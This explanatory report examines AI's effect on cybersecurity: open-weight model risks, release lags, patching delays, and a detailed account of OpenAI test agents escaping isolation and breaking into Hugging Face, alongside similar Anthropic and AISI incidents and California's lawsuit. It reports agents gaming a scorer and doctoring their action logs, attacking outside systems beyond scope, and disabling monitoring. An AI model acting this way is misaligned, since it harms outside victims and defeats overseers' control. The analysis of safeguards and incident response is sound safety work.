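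*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) considers the objection that restricting models still holds back typical attackers, because building an effective scaffold requires expertise. In the paper's own experiments, a system with expert assistance succeeded in all nine cases, while the autonomous version succeeded in none. The paper replies that the most dangerous groups already have the expertise, and that once someone publishes a scaffold, others can use it without building their own. This reply is strong for states and organised criminals. The objection was reasonable for beginners when the paper appeared in May, but it is weaker now that GLM-5.3 can complete long attacks in a simulation with little help.

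### The case for open weights

Defenders who run a model themselves don't depend on an outside company's judgement. Hugging Face needed that independence in July, when its first choice of model refused to help. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) identifies that model as Anthropic's Opus. A local model also lets a company analyse code that it isn't allowed to send to outsiders, and the provider can't change or withdraw the model halfway through a project. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

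The same paper on ethics replies that most users' hardware can run only small models, which are typically weaker than the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even at one byte each, they would fill 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Marlock would have to rent a machine, so it would depend on a cloud company instead of an AI company. That is still an improvement if cloud companies are easier to replace.

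Open-weight models are also cheap. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, using the developers' advertised prices. However, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that open weights replace the provider's fee with the cost of computers, engineers and checking. A model with a low price per task may cost a defender more in total if it reports many false flaws. False reports may cost attackers less, because they can test an exploit on their own copy of the software.

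The third benefit is scrutiny. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the argument that wide access lets more researchers audit a model, study its safety and find vulnerabilities together. But an auditor who finds a dangerous ability after release can only warn people about it, and attackers can keep the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one.

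The fact that released weights cannot be recalled matters most when a model gives attackers an ability they could not get before. If a model is only as capable as those already available to download, withholding its weights would deny defenders some benefit and do very little to prevent misuse.

### What can still be done?

A developer can release a model in stages. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, during which selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, as Baptista and Chen report, but those systems protect only Z.ai's own service.

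Two weeks, like Google's 13-day head start, is too short for companies that install patches as slowly as Marlock does. A longer delay would help more, but a developer that waits when its rivals don't may lose customers.

The delay also gives outsiders time to test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI reported on 23 July that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. If the results had been worrying, Moonshot would have had four days to reconsider publishing the weights, though the report did not require it to do so.

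Tests before release matter more for open weights because developers can't recall the weights once they are released. But these tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one, since a model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers used a poor scaffold. Testers should also assume that users will remove the model's refusals.

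Websites that host downloads can remove a dangerous model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual attackers, who may not know where else to look. Removal would do little to stop a group that already has a copy. Cloud companies have more influence over the use of large models, because few criminals own the machines needed to run them. These companies could check the identity of anyone who rents a large number of graphics processors and investigate unusual requests for more. But a thief using another company's cloud account would pass the identity check, so the host also needs to notice when activity on a legitimate customer's account changes.

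### How much time does a restriction buy?

The lag in the tests is not the same as the time that defenders gain. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the gap between release dates from the time attackers need to find a substitute, and from the time anyone needs to turn an ability into an attack or a working defence. As a rough guide,

time bought = the earliest date when attackers can use an equal model − the date when defenders first use it.

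Restricting a model delays attackers only until they first get access to it, whether by download, theft or a jailbreak. If a thief steals a vetted user's key on the first day, the restriction does not delay that thief at all. GTG-50020's failure and the absence of known cyber misuse of Mythos suggest that this is rare, but a single group may cause serious harm.

Project Glasswing's partners had a head start of about seven months, from April to November, over attackers who wait for a model they can download, if Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match the one the partners had. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 similar enough to end the head start, which would reduce it to less than five months. Even when people agree on the dates, the length of the head start depends on which abilities they count.

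Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag for the best cyber models, and cautious defenders should plan for four. The difference can determine whether a patch is installed in time. Suppose the maintainer of Marlock's login product takes ten weeks to find a flaw with a restricted model and six to write and release a patch, and Marlock takes three more to install it. With a seven-month lag, Marlock would finish these 19 weeks of work about 11 weeks early, but with a four-month lag it would finish more than a week late.

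The lag is also not constant. In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December, it judged that the lag had broadly held. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September, has since beaten AISI's hardest network, which Kimi K3.1 Pro could not do. If the same lag applies, an open-weight model will match Astra between January and April 2027. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models sometime that year.

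## Can a deployment setting produce an attack that nobody ordered?

Someone intended most of the attacks described so far. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. Safety engineers have long studied accidents, and two of their theories explain the intrusion differently and suggest different ways to prevent another.

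### Barriers and control

The British psychologist James Reason set out the first theory in *Human Error* (1990) and later work. An organisation puts several barriers, such as locks, alarms and trained staff, between a hazard and whatever it could harm. Every barrier has weaknesses, which Reason compared to the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

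Some holes are active failures, which are mistakes by people who work directly with the hazard, such as dismissing an alarm. Others are latent conditions, which result from earlier decisions by designers and managers and can go unnoticed for years. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target for prevention, because an organisation can find and repair them before a mistake exposes them.

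The reasoning is the same as for the layered safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The theory predicts that each extra independent barrier makes accidents much rarer, and that removing one makes the remaining barriers more important.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as a landing, so it shut off the engines in mid-air. The legs and the software both met their specifications.

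Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller may be a person, a program or a department. It needs a limit to enforce, a way to act, feedback, and an accurate model of the process it controls. Controllers also supervise one another, as when managers oversee the engineers who run a test. Her theory predicts accidents where feedback is poor, where nobody clearly has the authority to stop the process, or where the people in charge misunderstand the situation. It also predicts that controls weaken over time under pressure to save money and work faster.

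The theories overlap, since Reason also traced accidents to management decisions. They differ most in their remedies. Reason's theory supports adding barriers and repairing the holes in existing ones, while Leveson's suggests that another alarm will achieve little if the people who hear it misread it or lack the authority to act.

### The weeks before the intrusion

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark of real vulnerabilities, to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the tests without the safeguards used in its products, which include classifiers that block dangerous security work, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

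| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | Staff find that an internal service has been compromised and take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data. |
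| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems and starts to shut down ExploitGym. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

After the tests resumed, agents escaped their test environment and reached the internet. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages with one another and that 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. The agents had opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

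OpenAI had its first chance to stop the run two weeks before the intrusion, and it resumed testing only four days before. It didn't notice anything wrong until eight days after the intrusion began. These delays look worse in hindsight, because a hacking test produces a lot of activity that looks like hacking. But OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

### Why the warnings failed

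Reason's theory explains well why the test was so risky. Suppose an agent faces four independent barriers that each stop nine attempts in ten. Only one attempt in 10,000 gets past all four, and if 500 agents each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%. With only two of the barriers, one attempt in 100 gets through, and the chance that at least one of the 500 agents succeeds is over 99%.

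The example is too simple because it treats each attempt as separate. These agents shared what they learned, so hundreds of others could use a hole that one agent found. The holes in Reason's model also line up by chance, whereas these agents searched for them. This makes the problem more like defending against an intelligent opponent than preventing ordinary accidents, even though OpenAI had no human opponent.

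The theory is less helpful about 27 June. The monitoring tool worked, and staff promptly traced the activity to its source. They had feedback and could have stopped the run, but judged it unnecessary. Leveson would look for the error in their understanding of the situation. The same applies to 5 July, when staff found the compromised service, took it offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see how significant the communication between agents was. The repair closed some routes but did not change the agents' tendency to look for others.

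OpenAI's remedies draw on both theories. As Reason would recommend, it now requires risky tests to run behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that the failure of one does not expose everything else. It is also defining who may pause a test, which warning signs staff must escalate, and which teams must join the response. These measures address the weaknesses that Leveson's theory identifies.

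The most useful change may be that OpenAI now expects teams to pause an activity unless they can show that a severe alert is a false alarm. The safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes from receiving the alert to establish this conclusively. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

A simple calculation shows why this is sensible. If *p* is the chance that an alert signals a real intrusion, *H* the harm from ignoring a real one and *C* the cost of a pause, then pausing is worthwhile when

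*p* > *C* / *H*.

If a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and an intrusion at another company does $10 million of damage, staff should pause whenever they think the chance of a real intrusion is above 0.5%. These figures are invented, but a pause will usually cost far less than an intrusion.

In August, OpenAI reported that it relied on staff to order the pause and was still building a way to end tests when nobody responded. In September, Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Thirty minutes is less than 1% of the intrusion's two and a half days, so the rule could have prevented most of the damage if the alert had come early enough.

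### Accidents at Anthropic and AISI

Tests of Anthropic's Claude also affected outsiders, as OpenAI's test had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by a partner. The instructions falsely stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left a test environment connected to the internet.

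Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. It missed a set of records that also involved internet access, and found the fourth case there in August, seven months after it happened. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The size of that search makes the result reassuring about past tests, but a search done months later can't stop an intrusion.

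AISI had a similar accident while testing Claude Mythos 5, but it had given the model internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that this was AISI's standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. This case fits Leveson's theory better than Reason's. The connection worked as AISI had planned, and the model's cyber safeguards were off because the test required it. The danger came from combining these choices with a model that did not stay within the test's scope.

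In October, Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases from its tests and its staff's use of Claude, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities.

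Anthropic considers these actions much less serious than the earlier break-ins and reports that they had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

| Tests | Did the testers intend internet access? | What happened | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
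| OpenAI, July | No | Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face | More isolation, more monitoring and a rule for pausing tests |
| Anthropic, four earlier cases | No, a misconfiguration allowed it | Single agents entered other organisations' systems | A monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test |
| AISI, reported in August | Yes | Unapproved actions in nine of 43 runs | Internet access no longer standard |
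| Anthropic, disclosed in October | Yes, at least in some cases | Unapproved actions on real websites | No live internet access in internal evaluations |

Cutting off internet access is a strong measure because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an alert. But it makes tests less realistic, and it protects outsiders only while the cut-off holds, and OpenAI's did not. Anthropic's suspension also doesn't cover its staff's ordinary work, where some of the October cases happened.

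Anthropic's monitor acts earlier than OpenAI's 30-minute rule. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is safer if the monitor recognises the attempt, but it has to distinguish an escape from the hacking that the test requires. OpenAI's rule gives people time to make that judgement, but the agent can continue while they decide.

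### What accidents and misuse have in common

Most of the access rules described earlier would not have helped prevent the intrusion into Hugging Face. An identity check would have confirmed that the people running the agents worked for OpenAI and had permission to test them. There was no criminal account to ban, and the threat of prosecution could not deter an agent.

The accident was also easier to stop than misuse, because OpenAI did not want the attack to continue and could switch off the agents as soon as it knew about them. Criminals would not want to stop, and Hugging Face could not have switched off their models. Monitoring by whoever runs the model is therefore especially valuable against accidents, since one person who understands an alert can end the whole attack. OpenAI did not notice for eight days, so it missed the chance to end the attack sooner.

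At first, it hardly matters to the victim whether anyone ordered the attack. OpenAI's agents used login details of Hugging Face users that were already exposed on the internet, and the hacktivist GTG-50029 used exposed keys in much the same way. Replacing those login details and keys earlier would have hindered either attacker, as would giving each account access only to the data it needs or watching for accounts that suddenly behave oddly.

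Suppose an agent under test had reached the internet and found Marlock Haulage's login server. It would have got in as easily as the criminals did, because the server was missing a patch. The computer manager would still have had to shut the intruder out first. Who was responsible would matter later, when he wanted any data it had taken deleted or someone to pay for the damage. A company that knows its agents caused the break-in can help with both.

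Response time also matters in both kinds of attack. Agents work around the clock and can try many routes at once, so a defender who waits until Monday morning to read the weekend's alerts may be two days late. Hugging Face had to respond over a weekend while commercial models were refusing to analyse its logs.

### Was the model the cause?

One objection is that the setting gets too much of the blame, and that the cause was a model that did not keep to its task. Human security testers practise in badly isolated laboratories without breaking into other companies. OpenAI's agents had orders to hack, but KQED observes that they "were not told to leave the building".

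METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to get the answers to the test, as early accounts, including Hugging Face's, had held. By then, the agents had already found a way to produce an answer for any task without solving it properly. They spent nearly all their effort trying to make those answers look legitimate to the scorer, which included altering records of their own actions. Because the agents hid their cheating, it is harder to excuse their behavior as a misunderstanding of the exercise's limits.

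Anthropic's tests support the same conclusion. Its researchers edited the record of one incident to make the target look less like part of a simulation. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 recognised that real harm had become more likely but attacked anyway. So the false statement about the simulation can't fully explain what Claude did. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude never hid its actions or worked with other agents, and it sometimes tried to stop the task.

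But the setting also greatly affected the behaviour. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and scaffold from its products made models up to 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside the test. The task mattered too. The hardest 22% of the ExploitGym tasks, which may include some that nobody could solve, made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also let some agents work on them for far longer than its products allow.

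The hundredfold difference raises the question of whether the original test had to leave out instructions to stay within the exercise. To measure how well the models hack, OpenAI had to turn off the classifiers that block hacking. But a model told to attack only the assigned program can still show how well it attacks that program. Testers could include such instructions and lose little, though they would need to check that the instructions didn't lower the scores.

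Neither the model's behavior nor the setting was enough alone. Mythos 5 took no such actions in 34 of AISI's 43 runs, although the setting was the same. The model would not have attacked Hugging Face if it had been better behaved or properly isolated. The objection is right that developers need to train models to respect limits, even in a safer setting. But if 10% of runs led to an attempt on outside systems, training that cut that rate a hundredfold would still leave ten attempts in every 10,000 runs.

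For tests, however, the setting has to provide most of the protection, because developers run tests partly to find out how a new model behaves and can't yet rely on it to behave well. The line between model and setting is also less sharp than the objection assumes, because a model's behaviour results partly from its developer's decisions during training. In Leveson's theory, these decisions are part of the system that needs control. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it now plans to set levels of misbehaviour at which it will intervene during training.

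### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment it had built, without proper oversight. The complaint rejects the idea that the AI systems unexpectedly ran amok.

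The complaint's two main legal claims are that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public about its safeguards, and that its way of developing models is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the community shares. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, put growth ahead of safety, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment. The alert of 27 June and the decision to resume testing on 7 July are likely to matter here. A court would have to decide whether staff made a reasonable mistake or the company had failed to prepare them for a danger it knew about.

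The state also alleges that similar attacks on victims other than Hugging Face were discovered later, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that hold health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. These counts don't measure how serious the undisclosed incidents were. But organisations learn from near misses where their barriers are weak, and other developers can't learn from incidents that aren't disclosed.

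The complaint and OpenAI's report differ on how the company learned of the attack. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report describes an internal alert on 19 July, after which its staff found the connection and contacted Hugging Face. In either case, Hugging Face's public announcement came first, so OpenAI recognised its own agents' attack later than the victim did.

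OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and supplied mostly public or redacted material.

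Pusateri's comparison is fair, since Anthropic and AISI had accidents of their own. But it may not help OpenAI much in court. If every major lab knows about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, along with restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting each misled customer as a separate violation would produce a far larger sum. The orders could matter more than the money for the safety of future tests, especially if they required monitoring that the agents can't disable. Boone reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able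 to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

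## Can the software and services under attack be repaired in time?

A vulnerability in Marlock Haulage's login server is useful to criminals, spies and runaway test agents, and the same patch stops all of them. But the patch protects Marlock only after someone finds the flaw, the maintainer fixes it, and the computer manager installs the fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster. If repair and installation stay slow, attackers may benefit more than defenders.

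### From finding a flaw to installing a patch

People who find a flaw usually report it privately to the software's maintainer and agree to keep it secret for a while, often 90 days. The rest depends on other people:

| Step | Who does it | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder | No clear contact at the project |
| Confirmation | The maintainer | False alarms, duplicates and vague reports |
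| Patch | The maintainer | A repair that breaks something else |
| Release | The maintainer, then the makers of products that include the software | Testing, and several versions to support |
| Installation | Each user | Downtime, old equipment, or not knowing that the software is there |

Suppose the two volunteers who maintain the login product can confirm and repair five flaws a week. They can keep up with two reports a week, but if AI raises the number to 50, the backlog grows by 45 a week. An intruder with a similar model can find many of the same flaws. The volunteers would do best to repair the worst flaws first, but they have to read the reports to know which those are.

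Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old code with the new. Skilled attackers did this by hand long before AI. The attack system that Google found in November automated the work, as *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) also reports, and GLM-5.3 did the same with Firefox's fixes. Maintainers gain little by hiding a patch's purpose, because attackers can compare the code without an announcement, and users would not know to install the patch quickly.

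### How long do defenders have?

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) reports that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and mass attacks on it fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. Criminals were using one flaw in a popular web framework to install cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of its disclosure. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a later flaw that an AI research agent found in software from the company BeyondTrust. Google saw one group exploiting that flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven.

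Users are much slower. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) found that organisations took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls and remote-login gateways, and fully repaired only about 54% of those flaws.

Google Cloud advises organisations to block attacks on a new flaw within 24 hours, for example with a filter in front of the server, and to install the full patch within 72 hours. An organisation that met both targets would have finished a day before Google saw the first group exploit the BeyondTrust flaw, but it would have needed the filter to stop the miners. Marlock went three weeks without a patch, which is shorter than Verizon's median but more than two weeks beyond Google Cloud's 72-hour target.

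Installing patches quickly can't prevent zero-day attacks, because no patch exists yet. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports an average of 11 exploited zero-days a month from January to August 2026, up from eight a month in 2025, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. The count of all exploited vulnerabilities rose from 10.5 to 18 a month. Subtracting the zero-days leaves two or three a month in 2025 and seven in 2026, so the number of exploited flaws that already had a patch grew much faster.

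Google's analysts also attribute the overall increase mainly to rapid attacks on known, high-risk flaws. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patches than to look for new zero-days. The counts alone can't confirm this, because they don't record which tools the attackers used.

Better detection may explain part of the rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which recorded 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, warns that it may not know of every case and that its numbers may change as investigators discover past incidents. A company that now searches its logs with AI might notice a break-in it would have missed a year earlier. On the other hand, investigators have had less time to uncover the attacks of 2026, which makes the rise look smaller. Chance is a less likely explanation. If attackers had used zero-days independently and at the same rate in both periods, a difference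 this large would occur only about 1% of the time.

Meanwhile, the number of patches to consider has grown. Disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and those that Google rates as high-risk rose from 131 to 350. Greig reports that 141 of this year's disclosed flaws had been exploited by August, while more than 67,000 new ones had entered the main public catalogue by late September. Attackers are therefore known to have used only about two in every thousand. Most patches can safely wait a few weeks, but nobody knows for certain on the day of release which ones can't. The American cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws under attack, which helps Marlock's computer manager decide what to install first, but it adds a flaw only after somebody has used it.

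### The rush after the PHP patches

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, including those built with WordPress. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Both had a severity of 9.2 out of 10.

Amazon traced an attempt to use the flaws to 17 October, four days before the patches were released, and other security companies also saw attempts before the release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

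InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the repaired version and how to tell whether it had installed. Updating WordPress did not repair PHP. Tsai's round-up, *PHP2Shell* (2026), shows that some owners took their websites offline until they could install the patch. The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre did the same with its own site.

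Other companies also build PHP into their products, so the patch from PHP's maintainers was only the first of many. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Cisco, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Red Hat all published advisories, and that other suppliers were still checking their products a day later. Customers of such suppliers might have to wait for the supplier's own patch while attackers were already studying the one for PHP.

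The outcome was better than many had feared, at least at first. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that CISA confirmed on 26 October that attackers had exploited the flaws, but that a day later the extent was unclear and researchers had not seen mass exploitation. The rush to patch may have prevented it. Some attackers may also have broken in quietly and kept their access for later, and installing the patch would not have removed them.

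There is little evidence about AI's role. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz, who helped disclose the flaws, said leading AI models had made it substantially easier to turn the decade-old bug into a working exploit. Their judgement is about how hard the exploit was to write, and doesn't establish that the people behind the attempt on 17 October used AI.

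### What have defenders repaired?

Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but only part of the project is open to outside scrutiny. Anthropic reports some flaws directly to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed this ledger, in Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and again in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's own figures, as he gives them, are:

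| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. In total, fixes amount to 0.6% of all findings, or 3% of those made public. Poireault (2026) makes the same contrast in the headline *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

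These numbers understate what the project has repaired. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and patch quietly. He checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that only part of it is correct. The ledger can also be out of date, since Anthropic published it in May and did not update it until the beginning of September. A maintainer may have released a patch for a flaw that nobody has marked as fixed.

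Maintainers are responsible for only part of the gap, because they can't patch flaws they haven't heard about. In September the ledger listed only 2,096 findings, about 8% of the total, as reported to a maintainer. Much of the backlog therefore seems to have consisted of findings that had still not been checked and reported. A well-funded AI company could speed up that step by hiring people, but volunteer maintainers would then receive many more reports.

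Those volunteers already do a lot of checking that leads to no security patch. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real, yet the maintainers of curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Both figures could be right, because a finding can describe a real mistake that no attacker could use, and curl is only one project. If each report takes two hours to check, curl's maintainers would have spent 68 hours on the 34 reports, including 38 hours on those they rejected. VulnCheck complains that Anthropic's scanner for open-source software shifts this work onto maintainers.

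By 9 November, VulnCheck had linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks using two of them. The low number of known attacks is good news if maintainers repaired these flaws before criminals found them, but less so if criminals would never have tried to exploit most of them.

A company with paid developers can do far better. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two versions of its Chrome browser in June 2026, more than the 1,036 it had fixed in the previous 23 versions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). That is 536 per version, compared with 45 before. Google credits its AI tools, which not only find bugs but also record when each one entered the code, rate its severity and send it to the right developer. Google estimates that this saves its developers hundreds of hours a month. Not all 1,072 bugs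 were dangerous, but the example shows that a large organisation can speed up the steps that follow finding a bug as well as the search itself. Chrome also updates itself on most users' computers, an advantage that Marlock's login product lacks.

AI can also write patches. Google uses one agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them. Such a repair system typically proposes a change, checks that the attack no longer works, and runs the program's existing tests to see whether anything else has broken. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. Today's models are much stronger, so AI can probably repair more now.

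A maintainer still has to decide whether to accept an AI-written patch. The patch may block the attack in the report but leave a closely related one open, or remove a feature that the tests don't cover but a customer needs. Reviewing a good patch is usually quicker than writing one. If the finder attaches a patch and a test to each report, the two volunteers might handle 15 flaws a week instead of five, which would be a large improvement but not enough for 50 reports. Experts Todd interviewed for *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also regard repair as the bottleneck.

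### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The offence-defence balance describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that in several kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

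A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. Attackers find each one with probability *a*, and defenders independently find it and repair it in time with probability *d*. The number of flaws that attackers can use is, on average,

*N* × *a* × (1 − *d*).

Attackers find few flaws when neither side searches much. As both sides search harder, attackers find more flaws, many of which defenders still miss. Once both sides find nearly everything, defenders have repaired nearly every flaw the attackers know about.

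The last stage depends on repair. Compare a cloud company that installs updates every day with a hospital that has old equipment and can repair only half of the flaws it learns about. With 100 flaws, and both sides equally good at finding them, the average number that attackers can use is:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Cloud company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
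| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

Better AI endangers the cloud company for a while and then makes it safer. The hospital becomes less safe with every improvement in finding flaws, even though defenders have the same AI as attackers.

The model leaves out several things. Attackers may need only one flaw, so nine is still a lot. New code adds new flaws, although developers can use AI to check code before they release it. Attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever acts first. Unlike the hospital, the cloud company will often act before attackers do.

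Later work has divided the question into smaller ones. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) modelled phishing, vulnerability discovery, and the race between patches and exploits separately. This is sensible because AI could help defenders find flaws while helping criminals write better phishing emails. A single verdict on whether AI favours attack or defence would hide that difference, and the one between the hospital and the cloud company.

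### Avoid, defend and remedy

If the hospital can't repair its equipment, it has to reduce the danger in other ways. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues observe that most proposals for managing AI's risks try to control which systems developers build and who gets them. They expect this to become harder as more developers can build a given system, so they also propose measures that help society cope with dangerous AI. Some make harmful use less likely (avoid), some prevent that use from causing harm (defend), and others limit the damage afterwards (remedy).

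| | Hospital with old equipment | Cloud company that updates daily |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | A known policy of not paying ransoms, and police action against gangs | Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power |
| Defend | A separate network for old scanners, which only a few named computers can reach | Patches within hours, tried on a few machines first |
| Remedy | Paper procedures, tested backups, and agreements to send patients elsewhere | Quick return to the previous version, and copies of customers' data in another place |

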